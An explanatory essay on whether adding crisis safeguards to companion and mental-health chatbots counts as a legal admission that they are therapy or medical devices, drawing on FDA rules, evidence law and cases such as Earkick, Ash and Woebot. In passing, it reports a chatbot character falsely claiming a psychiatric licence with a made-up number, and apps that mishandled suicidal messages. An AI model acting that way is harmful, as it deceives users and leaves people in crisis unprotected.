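# When adding a safeguard counts as a legal admission about what an AI product is

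## The argument against adding a safeguard

Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, are programs that people talk to for company. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) distinguishes these programs, which are designed for a personal and continuing relationship, from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people also use for emotional support although nobody built or marketed them for it. Makers of both kinds have to decide what the program does when a user writes about wanting to die, whether it ever tells a user to see a doctor, and whether it carries a disclaimer such as "not a therapist" or "not financial advice". Features and notices like these, meant to reduce harm to users, are called safeguards. The legal worry is that adding a safeguard may also be an admission, because the maker seems to concede that the product is therapy,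 medical care or professional advice.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a small company sells a companion app as entertainment. Its engineers propose a crisis protocol, a set procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicide or self-harm in a conversation. The app would check every message and show a suicide helpline number when it found a warning sign. If a user kept returning to the subject, the app would suggest seeing a doctor or therapist, a step known as clinical escalation. The company's lawyer asks the engineers to leave all of this out, arguing that the store listing calls the app a friend and friends do not run suicide screening. Once the company builds the screening, a regulator or a bereaved family's attorney can say that the company knew it was running a mental health service.

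*The health risks of generative AI-based wellness apps* (De Freitas and Cohen, 2024) reported that people sometimes bring mental health problems to such apps and even look for support there during a crisis. Carly's *Why AI-based wellness apps may not be safe* describes their audit of several popular companion apps, in which around 3 to 5% of user interactions had explicit mental health content, and a significant share of those concerned suicide or self-harm. De Freitas later told the Harvard Gazette, in *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025), that at least one app had a screener for the word "suicide" but was unprepared for a message such as "I want to cut myself". These interactions are too common to ignore, but arguably too rare to make therapy the app's purpose.

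### Four premises

Written out in full, the lawyer's objection is the admission argument, and it has four premises:

1. The safeguard signals that the maker expects users who are ill, in crisis or relying on the product's advice.
2. Regulators and courts use that signal to decide what the product is, or what its maker owes to users.
3. The burdens that follow cost the maker more than liability for leaving the safeguard out.
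4. No wording or design would give users the protection without sending the signal.

The conclusion that the company should leave the safeguard out depends on all four premises. People who know the field accept some and reject others. ORCHA, a firm that assesses health apps, writes that building crisis detection "can push you toward device status, and leaving it out is worse". This is a vendor's opinion, but ORCHA agrees with the lawyer about what the safeguard signals legally while disagreeing that adding it is worse than leaving it out.

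The strength of the signal depends on the safeguard. A helpline number at the foot of every screen reveals little about who uses the app, but a detector that reads each message has to infer something about the person typing. Hanson points out in *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that such inferences can count as protected health data under state laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act. A company that runs a detector and keeps its results therefore has records of which users seemed to be in danger, and can hardly claim later that it didn't know.

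Still, expecting vulnerable users is different from offering them treatment. A railway company that posts a helpline number on its platforms expects some suicidal passengers, but nobody considers the company a clinic. The lawyer would reply that a railway does not hold long, intimate conversations with its passengers about how they feel. Much of the dispute depends on whether the law distinguishes between expecting vulnerable users and intending to treat them, which it may do in some areas but not others.

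The admission argument is also narrower than the usual public complaint about liability. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh argue that companies will invest less in detecting suicide risk if any conversation later linked to a death can lead to a lawsuit. They expect these companies to push the 988 crisis line on users whether or not anyone has mentioned suicide. In their argument, the legal risk comes from failing to prevent a death, and adding a safeguard doesn't count as an admission.

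Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) say in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that some chatbots answer a user in crisis with little more than a templated hotline referral, in order to limit their developers' liability. This is hard to reconcile with the lawyer's advice, because it implies that a cautious lawyer would insist on the helpline number. Several of the paper's authors have worked for Microsoft, so they have some familiarity with the industry, but they cite no company's own explanation of its design. Fear of liability could plausibly lead a company either to add a safeguard or to leave it out, depending on which liability its lawyers have in mind.

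### Three meanings of "admission"

The lawyer's objection runs together three legal events that differ in who decides, what triggers them and whether anyone has to be hurt first.

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or functions. Software can qualify. The maker's purpose for the product is called its "intended use", or "intended purpose" in British law. Gennari and Palmieri (2026) conclude in *AI Companions for Mental Health* that the maker's stated purpose settles doubtful cases in both the European Union and the United States. A company that has always called its app a friend could therefore lose its non-medical status if adding a safeguard implied a medical purpose.

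Under the federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), in the eCFR, evidence of intent may come from a product's design as well as its advertising. It may also come from the maker's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose nobody advertised. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) quotes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as counting "product characteristics" as part of design. A crisis detector is a product characteristic, so the lawyer's worry has some support in the text.

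Licensing law raises a similar question about how to categorise a product. States reserve some work, such as medicine and psychotherapy, for people who hold a licence, and doing that work without one can be unlawful even if the client comes to no harm. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a lawsuit over a chatbot character called Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry". According to the suit, Emilie told a state investigator that she was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a made-up licence number. Those are explicit claims to professional status, but the companion app's lawyer fears that merely telling a user to see a psychiatrist implies that the software has assessed the user and found a need for one.

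Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. The hearsay rule doesn't exclude a party's own statement when the party's opponent offers it. Lawyers call this a party admission, and under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, it can include an employee's statement on a matter within the scope of the job. If an engineer at the company being sued wrote to a colleague that users treat the app as their therapist, the hearsay rule will probably not keep that message from a jury.

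The term "party admission" is misleading, because a party admission need not concede fault or anything else. In 2011 the committee responsible for the rule replaced "admissions" with "statements" in the rule's title because, as *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents* quotes it, a statement can qualify "even if it 'admitted' nothing". A disclaimer is plainly a statement, but a detector is harder to classify. The committee's original note, printed with the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 801*, puts conduct outside the hearsay rule unless the person meant it as an assertion, and engineers who build a detector are normally trying to catch warning signs, not to assert something about their product. But if the hearsay rule does not apply, it cannot keep the detector out of evidence, and the company has to find another rule that will. If the detector is admitted, the jury only weighs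 it as evidence, and the company can explain why it built the detector.

**An act that creates a duty.** Negligence is the ordinary legal claim for harm through carelessness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the injured person must prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. A motorist owes other road users reasonable care. The law is much less settled on whether a chatbot company owes its users any protection from suicide, and companies have contested it. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) summarises Character.AI's defence, which argued among other things that the complaint against it "has not alleged a cognizable legal duty".

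A company that relies on that defence has good reason not to create the duty itself. Under the doctrine of voluntary undertaking, someone who takes on a protective task without being obliged to may then have to perform it with care. Before the detector exists, the companion app's lawyer can argue that the company never promised to watch for suicidal users. Once it exists, the family of a user whose message it missed can argue that the company took on the job and did it badly. Some messages will be missed, and Hanson describes a test in which a chatbot treated a remark about wondering about death as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

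One of these events can happen without the others. A crisis protocol might create a duty of care without turning the app into a medical device, and the FDA can still consider the protocol even if a judge keeps it from a jury. A lawyer who says only that the feature "would be an admission" hasn't told the engineers which of these outcomes to worry about.

### The costs on each side

The third premise compares two costs, and the cost of regulation is easier to describe. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a discussion paper for an advisory committee, explains that a company whose software is a device needing review must submit evidence before sale and report certain injuries and malfunctions afterwards. For mental health products, that evidence typically means a randomised trial with a convincing sham version, because so many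 people in such trials improve when given a placebo. By November 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health. It had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices of any kind, most of them available only on prescription. Operating under these conditions would be a very different business for a company whose app anyone can download. In Europe, ORCHA estimates that certifying a moderate-risk device takes 13 to 24 months and costs €10,000 to €30,000 in certifiers' fees, not including the cost of clinical evidence.

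Those are the costs of the fuller route, however. The FDA generally exempts the lowest-risk devices from review before sale, and it chooses not to enforce its requirements against some low-risk software. The strength of the lawyer's comparison therefore depends on how accurately the lawyer guesses the FDA would treat the companion app.

A company can also face liability for leaving the safeguard out. A plaintiff can sue for negligence or under strict product liability, which doesn't require proof that anyone was careless, only that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury. Plaintiffs often prove a design defect by pointing to a safer design that the maker could have used, and an app with a working crisis protocol is an obvious candidate. Whether software counts as a "product" is disputed. Many courts have treated it as a service or a bundle of ideas,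 but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), some recent decisions have gone the other way, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over an underage user of a character chatbot.

Reports of such lawsuits often leave unclear how much a court has decided. The account of Emilie's false licence is an allegation, which is one side's claim about what happened. In early rulings, judges commonly assume that the allegations are true and decide only whether the law would then provide a remedy. The product liability decision in *Garcia* was such a ruling, and it let claims go forward without finding that the chatbot caused any harm. A settlement ends a case by agreement, usually for money, without deciding who was at fault. Federal evidence rules also generally prevent a later plaintiff from using a settlement to prove that the same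 claim was valid.

As of August 2026, the Congressional Research Service described the lawsuits over health-related AI as generally in their early phases, with no findings on the merits. The companion app's lawyer is therefore comparing a regulatory burden of roughly known size with a liability that no court has yet measured. State legislatures have also added to that liability, since nearly a dozen states now require crisis protocols in companion chatbots.

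The fourth premise, that no alternative would do, is only partly a legal question. It is also a question about people in distress. The company could add a disclaimer beside the helpline number. De Freitas and Cohen recommend that apps do both, warning users that the software is not capable of therapy and linking them to professional help. But Christian Espinosa, who runs a medical device security consultancy, told TechInformed that a "not medical advice" notice "will not save you" if the product behaves as though it were making clinical judgments.

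The company could instead drop the detector and show everyone the same helpline link, which would reveal nothing about any particular user. But a fixed link cannot interrupt a conversation that is going wrong, and Kaveladze and colleagues warn that even a referral triggered by a user's message can seem cold enough to discourage a teenager from asking for help again. They would rather change the legal consequences of detection than remove the detector, and suggest that governments consider shielding developers from liability if they can show that their product follows agreed guidelines for crisis support.

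## What developers have withheld, relabelled or withdrawn

The companion app's lawyer wants the company to leave the crisis protocol out. A company with the same worry could instead relabel the product, stop selling it where the rules look threatening, or add the safeguard and insist that the product still isn't therapy. Developers have done all three openly, and some have explained why. It is harder to link a missing safeguard to fear of making a legal admission. Several apps respond badly to users in crisis, but none of the companies discussed below has said publicly that it left a safeguard out for that reason.

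### From "therapist" to "self care"

Earkick makes a mental health chatbot. In *AI chatbots are here to help with your mental health* (2024), an Associated Press story published by KSL, co-founder Karin Andrea Stephan said she did not mind other people calling the app a form of therapy, "but we don't want to go out there and tout it". On its website, the company said it did not provide medical care, diagnosis or treatment. Glenn Cohen, De Freitas's co-author, thought a developer that was really worried about people using its app for mental health services should use a blunter disclaimer, such as "This is just for fun".

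According to Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, Earkick, by contrast, adopted the word "therapist" after users began writing it in their reviews, so that the app would show up in searches. Its website came to offer "Your empathetic AI counselor, equipped to support your mental health journey". In late September 2025, Earkick dropped the therapy and medical terms and relabelled its cartoon panda a "chatbot for self care".

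Stephan adopted the word for a commercial reason. Shastri reports no reason for dropping it, but Illinois and Nevada had passed laws that year against products that claim to provide mental health treatment, with fines of up to $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada. Fear of those laws would explain the new wording well, although Stephan called the Illinois law "very muddy" and kept the app available there.

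The relabelled app had safeguards. Users could set up a "panic button" to call someone they trusted, and the chatbot would "nudge" them towards a therapist if their mental health got worse. The button reveals little about what Earkick thinks its product is, because the user decides when to press it and the software infers nothing. The nudge reveals more, because the software has to assess how the user is doing. It is the kind of clinical escalation that the companion app's lawyer fears most, and Earkick offered it while dropping the word "therapist".

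Stephan also told Shastri that Earkick was not designed as a suicide prevention app, and that the company would not call the police if a user told the bot about thoughts of self-harm. A lawyer could have drafted that statement, because it limits what the company has promised to do, but it could equally be a plain description of a small company's product. Fortune's headline said the chief executive was nervous because the app was not designed for suicide prevention, but in the story itself, Stephan's stated worry is whether the states can keep up with the technology.

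Earkick's App Store listing now uses the name "Self Care AI Coach", but the change of label may do little to settle whether the app has a medical purpose. The description ends by saying that the app offers no diagnostic measurements or treatment advice, and it tells users in a crisis to contact a doctor. It also promises to "reduce anxiety by up to 50%", and the version notes advertise "clinical-grade tools". A regulator looking for signs of a medical purpose would surely consider the anxiety figure before the safeguards.

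The app is no longer on the App Store. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, a set of safety tests on products that teenagers use, reports that it disappeared in April 2026, during testing, and that users got no notice or public explanation. It is unknown whether the law had anything to do with its disappearance.

### Ash: therapy at launch, wellbeing before the regulator

Slingshot AI, an American start-up, changed its description of its chatbot, Ash, within months. In July 2025 it introduced Ash as "the first AI designed for therapy". HLTH's *Slingshot AI Launches Ash* (2025) reports that the company had raised $93 million in total, had 50,000 users during testing, and had trained its model on several styles of therapy, including cognitive behavioural therapy. Slingshot's clinical adviser Thomas Insel, a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, said Ash was trained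 to deliver "high-quality, evidence-based therapy". But the message was never entirely consistent, as another member of the team said that Slingshot was not trying to replicate traditional therapy.

In slides for the FDA, Slingshot AI presented Ash as a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles such as stress and relationships. On its help page, reproduced in the slides, Slingshot denied that Ash treats or diagnoses disorders and wrote that it "isn't built for crisis situations". The company's design principles nevertheless included watching for high-risk messages, switching to safer modes of response and referring users to crisis services staffed by people.

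One slide in Slingshot's presentation to the FDA shows how its chatbot, Ash, should respond to a possible crisis. A user who has just lost a job and a partner asks for the tallest building in Chicago. An unnamed chatbot "not designed for wellbeing" expresses sympathy, names the Willis Tower and gives its height. Ash asks whether the user is having any thoughts of self-harm and offers to share resources. Slingshot chose the example, so it isn't evidence of how often Ash catches such messages, but it is striking evidence of what the company thought prudent. The FDA decides what counts as a medical device, and Slingshot showed the agency its crisis detection while arguing that it should keep applying its lenient policy on general wellness products. These products encourage healthy living without claiming to diagnose or treat disease, and the FDA largely leaves the low-risk ones alone. The companion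 app's lawyer would have told Slingshot to hide the slide or, preferably, never to build the feature.

Slingshot did more to undermine its wellness label with its claims about Ash's effects. Aguilar (2025), a reporter for the health news site STAT, covered a 300-person trial in which the company claimed that Ash had helped improve symptoms of depression and anxiety. Those are names of illnesses, so claiming to improve their symptoms sounds much more medical than referring users to a helpline.

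The wellness label worked less well in Britain. In January 2026 Slingshot told British users that Ash would no longer be available. Aguilar (2026), in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*, reported that the company was concerned about breaching regulations, and that the United Kingdom leaves "little wiggle room" for products that claim a wellness purpose to avoid being classed as devices.

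Slingshot's chief executive gave users a different explanation, quoted by Megan Coder of the Society for Digital Mental Health: "There isn't a clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products like ours". Coder adds in a slide deck that the company had spent months talking to regulators, and attributes the exit to regulatory ambiguity, "not a safety failure". Both accounts can be true if British law clearly covers a product like Ash but gives its maker no obvious way to comply. The crisis features are not given as the reason in either account. If the wellness label was the problem, Slingshot would probably have gained nothing by removing those features.

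The withdrawal left some users without support, although Slingshot is the only source for how many. In the company's survey of former users, 27% had turned to general-purpose AI and 26% had no support at all. Coder takes this to mean that most did not move to a therapist, but the slides do not account for the remaining 47% or give the number of people surveyed. British regulators have since taken up the wider problem, and MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) announced a test programme in November to work out how to evaluate the safety of such products.

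Slingshot also left Illinois, where the objection was to AI therapy itself. Shastri found that people who downloaded Ash there got a message urging them to write to their legislators. The company complained that "misguided legislation" had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm.

### Two closures

Woebot, a chatbot launched in 2017 by the Stanford-trained psychologist Alison Darcy, went further than most in seeking regulatory approval. Its replies followed written rules because Darcy thought this was safer than having a language model generate them. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that in 2021 the FDA gave Woebot's postpartum depression product a "breakthrough device" designation, which is meant to speed up the review of promising devices. The company submitted the product for review but had "paused" the effort by 2024. It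 retired its main app on 30 June 2025.

Darcy told Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, that Woebot shut down because the FDA's requirements were costly and difficult to meet. STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) adds her view that AI is moving faster than the agency can regulate it. This is good evidence for at least half of the admission argument's third premise, namely that the regulatory burden can be heavy enough to end a product. But Woebot took on that burden by applying for review of a product meant to treat a named illness, not by adding a safeguard.

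In 2024 Woebot told customers that it did not provide crisis counselling or suicide prevention, but it also gave out hotline details whenever its software recognised a possible emergency. That recognition was unreliable. According to KSL, when a researcher typed that she wanted to climb a cliff and jump off it, Woebot congratulated her on looking after her mental and physical health.

Joe Braidwood, the founder of Yara AI, came closer to discussing the lawyer's problem. Sage Loves Tech's *What we can learn about mental health and product safety* recounts that Braidwood, a technology executive, and a clinical psychologist spent a year building and running the therapy chatbot before deciding that it was unsafe. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* quotes him as saying in his announcement that AI becomes "dangerous" the moment someone truly vulnerable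 reaches out. The underlying models were poor at tracking changes over time, so there was no reliable way to tell whether Yara was the right level of support for a given user.

Behavioral Health Business summarises the fuller explanation Braidwood gave Fortune in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025). Yara had needed to decide where mental health support ended and health care began, partly to protect users and partly because of its own potential liability. The Illinois ban then made fundraising harder, and the issue was "no longer academic".

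Yara was concerned about both liability and the boundary between wellness and care. But Braidwood's complaint about detecting vulnerable users was that the technology could not do it well enough. Nothing suggests that Yara could have done it but held back for fear of making an admission. He closed the product and published its prompting materials so that people who already turn to general-purpose chatbots for support might have a better experience. A company that wanted to stay in business might have responded to the same doubts by promising users less.

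### Skating the line

These cases fit a business pattern that lawyers had described before the current chatbots arrived. In *Skating the line between general wellness products and regulated devices*, Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2022) explain that a firm can first launch a low-risk wellness product, which needs no FDA review. It then collects data from users, improves the product and finds out whether anyone will pay for it. If the prospects look good, the firm applies to sell a version as a medical device, and it may keep the wellness version on sale.

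Simon and colleagues' main example is Happify, which sold a wellness app. After the FDA relaxed some of its rules on psychiatric software during the pandemic, Happify drew on its existing users and data to launch Ensemble, a prescription product for major depression and generalised anxiety, and kept its wellness services. Simon and colleagues see benefits in this approach. Small firms can test an idea before paying for regulatory review, and a product that begins as an expensive app may become a device that insurance covers. One drawback is that more unsafe or ineffective products reach the public than would if the FDA reviewed them all.

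A firm using this strategy has a reason to protect its wellness label in the early years, which could lead it to leave safeguards out. The firms that Simon and colleagues describe tend to use disclaimers instead, which they call a tactic that producers have perfected over decades. SeizAlarm, a phone app, detects movements that resemble a seizure and automatically notifies the user's emergency contacts. Its maker adds that nobody should use the app for diagnosis or as a substitute for medical care. The app is similar to a suicide detector with a helpline attached, since it infers that something is wrong and brings in another person. SeizAlarm's presence on the market doesn't prove that the FDA would approve of this arrangement, but its maker evidently thought it worth trying.

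Simon and colleagues also note how hard it is to say when a product has become a device. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. A developer adds one feature after another, and no single addition seems important enough to turn the product into a device. The companion app's engineers can argue that one crisis protocol is a very small addition, while the lawyer can answer that nobody knows which addition will matter.

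Simon and colleagues say in their notes that they make no claims about firms' motives for staying on the wellness side and have no inside knowledge of them. But in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, written for the research institute Data & Society, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) assert that many chatbot developers "deliberately frame their products as wellness, lifestyle, or 'companionship' tools" to escape device regulation.

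The assertion is plausible, and Slingshot's change of wording between its launch and its appearance before the FDA is at least consistent with it. But the research behind the comment concerns everyday chatbot use, which can show that a companion app serves some users as a therapist but not why the maker called it a companion. Even if Singh and colleagues are right about the motive, a developer could choose the wellness label for that reason and still build a good crisis protocol.

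### Adding the safeguard anyway

Many developers seem to use that combination routinely, whatever the quality of the protocol. The maker of Rosebud, a journalling app that uses AI to comment on entries, calls it "a companion to therapy". KQED reports that when a user writes about self-harm or domestic abuse, the app acknowledges the experience and then suggests professional help. Slingshot AI's App Store listing for Ash states both that users should not rely on Ash in a crisis and that those who are in one should seek professional help.

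Two products that schools provide to their students, Alongside and Sonar, have the most demanding protocols. Neither is presented as therapy. On Sonar, students text human coaches, and the AI only suggests replies and flags concerns. Alongside lets students talk to a chatbot but alerts school staff when a conversation becomes worrying. When Common Sense Media's researchers posed as students in crisis, a person phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. However, Alongside marked at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None".

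These two companies would be taking a very large risk if escalating to a human were widely seen as admitting that a product is therapy. But their position differs from that of the companion app's maker, which has not been given a guardian's phone number. They supply schools, which already have counsellors and duties towards their pupils and so probably expect a supplier to escalate.

Developers of general-purpose chatbots provide the other contrary evidence. Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, an opinion piece against FDA regulation, describes how OpenAI used advice from mental health professionals to help ChatGPT recognise distress, calm conversations and guide people towards in-person care. OpenAI has also introduced parental controls. Anthropic is working with ThroughLine, a crisis support organisation whose professionals are helping to shape how Claude handles sensitive conversations.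 Both companies can afford excellent lawyers, who evidently did not veto these features.

That counts against any claim that the admission argument governs the industry, but it should carry limited weight for a small companion app. People use ChatGPT for homework, code and recipes, and OpenAI can point to those uses if someone alleges that the product is really a therapist. An app that sells only intimate conversation has fewer other uses to point to. OpenAI also has so many users that it would struggle to plead ignorance. By its own figures, about 0.07% of them show signs of a mental health crisis, and Behavioral Health Business puts the number expressing mental distress to ChatGPT at hundreds of thousands a week.

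Reason draws the opposite conclusion to the lawyer's, citing these safeguards as grounds for leaving chatbots unregulated because companies are already reducing the risk themselves. It also argues that mental health chatbots fall outside device law partly because they "do not evaluate users before or after interactions". A crisis detector has to evaluate the user during the interaction, at least roughly, so a company that relied on both points would have to reconcile them.

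### What an omission would look like

No developer quoted in these interviews, listings and presentations says that it left out a crisis protocol, a clinical escalation or a disclaimer because adding one would be an admission. Stephan's remark about suicide prevention comes closest, but it describes a limit without giving a reason. A franker statement could exist in a court filing, sworn testimony or the public comments sent to the FDA.

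Weak safeguards are easy to find. Common Sense Media tested three publicly available apps, including Earkick, and reported that one repeatedly told users to contact a crisis line without giving them a number. Another, Wysa, let a user who had expressed suicidal intent leave the crisis procedure by choosing "You misunderstood", then moved on to a new topic. But both apps had crisis protocols, however poor, and a lawyer who feared that safeguards would count as admissions would presumably want none. Bad design or low investment explains the flaws at least as well as that fear does. De Freitas gave a similar explanation to the Harvard Gazette, saying that app guardrails are often not very thoughtful until "something really bad happens", after which companies deal with the problem more thoroughly.

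Outsiders would struggle to find out if a company had followed the lawyer's advice. Attorney-client privilege generally protects what a client and a lawyer tell each other for the purpose of legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A bereaved family's attorney could establish that the app had no detector and could ask the engineers whether they had ever proposed one. The attorney normally couldn't obtain the lawyer's memo explaining why the company should refuse.

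Settlements also keep information about safeguard decisions private. Coder lists *Garcia v. Character Technologies* as settled, after Character.AI and Google agreed terms in January 2026. A settled case never reaches trial, where witnesses would have to explain in public how the company chose its safeguards. Companies have no reason to volunteer that explanation. If a founder told a reporter that the app had no suicide screening because screening would attract regulators, future plaintiffs could quote the statement as a party admission.

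Better evidence may come from proceedings that are still open. In July 2026 the law firm Steptoe counted a dozen product liability cases over ChatGPT's role in suicides and other mental health harms, now consolidated in one court in San Francisco. It also noted that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has sent compulsory orders to seven companies whose chatbots act as companions. The commission wants to know how these companies measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers, and a full answer would have to describe the safeguards a company considered as well as those it built. The most revealing documents would be messages in which engineers repeat what the lawyers told them, but a company could claim privilege over many of those too.

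## When a safety feature makes software a medical device

In device law, the companion app's lawyer fears that a crisis protocol will turn a product that needed no review into one that needed review before it went on sale. Regulators in the United States and Britain both look at the maker's purpose, but neither relies only on what the maker says it is. They differ in how far a safeguard can go before it makes a product a device. American policy expressly allows a wellness product to suggest seeing a health professional, while British guidance includes an example in which a safety feature can make software a device.

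### How the FDA proves intent

The regulation in the eCFR concerns "objective intent", not what the company's founders privately had in mind. The FDA can point to advertising, design and the circumstances in which the company distributes the product as evidence of that intent.

The FDA explained how it applies the regulation in a preamble in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's official journal. Much of the preamble describes cases in which a label failed to protect the seller. A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana as incense and potpourri marked "not for human consumption". The judge told jurors to ask what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, and they convicted every defendant. In another case, a manufacturer argued that it did not intend its gloves for medical procedures. The court disagreed, partly because the only customer, the federal government,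 bought them solely for medical use.

A disclaimer would therefore do little to protect a company whose customers plainly used its product for medical care. But in both cases, buyers wanted the product for the use the seller denied. Only a small minority of the interactions De Freitas and Cohen audited were explicitly about mental health, so a regulator would find it much harder to infer a companion app's overall purpose from them.

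The FDA's use of a maker's knowledge as evidence has one limit. A device does not acquire a new intended use merely because its maker knows that health care providers are using it in an unapproved way. This limit protects only products already lawfully sold as medical devices, as the FDA confirms in a footnote to the preamble. A companion app sold as entertainment is not covered, and its users are not health care providers anyway, so the FDA could cite the company's knowledge that people in crisis use the app. That knowledge might not be enough by itself. The regulation says that intent "may" be shown in this way, and the FDA writes that a single piece of evidence sometimes settles the question and sometimes has to be combined with others.

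This helps the lawyer less than it appears to, because the company probably already knows from user reviews, support emails and published research that some people write to companion apps about suicide. Leaving out the detector only avoids creating a more detailed record of who those people are and keeps one piece of design evidence from the FDA.

That design evidence probably would not prove much. The FDA's examples include a stent sized for a different use from the one its maker declares, and a "therapeutic massager" whose ultrasonic waves do not physically massage anything. These designs make little sense unless the maker intends a use it has not declared. A suicide detector makes sense in an entertainment product, just as lifeboats make sense on a ferry. The lawyer can reply that the detector does nothing until a user seems to be in danger, so the company must have designed it for people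 who are ill. But that shows only that the company expects some users to be ill, not that it intends to treat them.

The FDA has come close to answering the lawyer's question. A commenter on the draft rule asked the agency to treat only promotional conduct as evidence of a company's intent. The FDA refused, but it said, for example, that if a company learns doctors are prescribing its drug for an unapproved use and sends them extra safety warnings to reduce the risk to those patients, it would not consider the warnings relevant to intended use.

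So a company can warn people about a use of its product without the FDA concluding that the company intends that use. The example concerns an approved drug and an audience of health care providers, and a chatbot company could not rely on it as a promise. Still, the reasoning applies fairly well to a crisis protocol. A regulator that treated precautions as proof of intent would give companies a reason to keep quiet about dangers they knew of.

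### The exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software

In 2016 Congress narrowed the device definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. One exclusion covers software intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", as long as it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) distinguishes this exclusion from the FDA's policy on software that connects healthy living with a named chronic disease. Such software can still be a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements if the risk is low. An app that promises to help people manage stress is therefore not a device, while an app that tracks sleep and exercise because good habits "may help living well with anxiety" may be a device for which the FDA does not enforce those requirements.

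A crisis protocol fits neither description well. Showing a helpline number to someone who wants to die is hardly lifestyle advice, and the lawyer would point to the word "prevention" in "suicide prevention". The engineers would answer, with good reason, that a company needs an exclusion only if its product would otherwise be a device. Software for storytelling and companionship is not intended to diagnose or treat anything, so it doesn't have to qualify as wellness software to escape regulation.

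The exclusion also applies to individual software functions rather than whole products, so the FDA could in principle assess the detector separately from the conversation and decide that only the detector has a medical use. That would still be a serious problem for a small company, but a narrower one than the lawyer describes, because the company would not have conceded that its chatbot is a therapist.

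### What a wellness product may tell its users

In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, whose fitness wristband estimated the wearer's blood pressure. WHOOP sold the feature as a wellness tool, but the agency said that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the wellness label made no difference. A lawyer could cite the letter as a recent example of the FDA inferring a medical purpose from what a feature does.

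Six months later the agency appeared to change its position, though no statute had changed. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced a 2019 policy, includes the example of a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure to help people assess their activity and recovery. The FDA counts this as a low-risk wellness product if the maker has validated the blood pressure values and makes no claim implying clinical use. A company that designs its safeguards around the FDA's current position has to accept that it may not last, and the guidance binds neither the agency nor anyone else.

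In the guidance, the FDA says that it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to find out whether they are devices. It then lists five features that take a product outside this policy, whether they appear in the labelling, the advertising, the user interface or the way the product works:

1. It refers to a specific disease, clinical condition or diagnostic threshold.
2. It gives alerts or prompts that recommend or require a specific clinical action.
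3. It offers treatment guidance meant to inform or direct medical care.
4. It claims to be clinically accurate, "medical or clinical grade", or a substitute for a device the FDA has authorised.
5. Its stated purpose is to diagnose, screen for, monitor or manage a disease or condition.

The phrase "clinical-grade tools" in Earkick's App Store listing would count as the fourth feature, but it had nothing to do with the app's safeguards. The second feature will interest the lawyer more, because a message telling a suicidal user to see a psychiatrist is a prompt, and seeing a psychiatrist sounds like a clinical action.

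But the FDA makes room for a form of clinical escalation immediately afterwards. A wellness product may notify users that "evaluation by a healthcare professional may be helpful" when its outputs fall outside the ranges appropriate for wellness. The notice has to meet four conditions:

- It does not name a disease or medical condition.
- It does not describe the output as abnormal, pathological or diagnostic.
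- It contains no clinical threshold, diagnosis or treatment recommendation.
- It does not provide ongoing alerts or monitoring intended to manage a disease or condition.

The FDA decided that a product could tell a user to see a doctor and remain a wellness product. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that giving this advice concedes that the product is medical. The decision also weakens the fourth premise of the admission argument, that no wording would protect users without sending the signal, because the FDA's conditions are mostly about wording.

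FDA staff explained the conditions at an online town hall in February 2026. Aneesh Deoras, an assistant director in the agency's devices centre, used the example of a resting heart rate of 100 beats per minute, an accepted clinical threshold for tachycardia (an abnormally fast heartbeat). A wellness product may notify the user at that threshold, but the notice should not state the number or mention tachycardia. It could say that the user's resting heart rate was high over the past few days and to check with a doctor if this is unexpected. It should not use colours or sounds that mark the result as abnormal.

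Deoras added that these limits don't rule out thresholds that users set for themselves or that are based on what is typical for a user. In those cases, a notice may even state the numbers.

The software may therefore apply a clinical test internally, so long as it does not present the result as a clinical finding. This gives developers latitude but is slightly odd for users, who learn that something was "high" but not what doctors would consider too high. A company could base a crisis protocol's detector on clinical research into warning signs without automatically losing the product's wellness status, but the message to the user would still have to be plain and unclinical.

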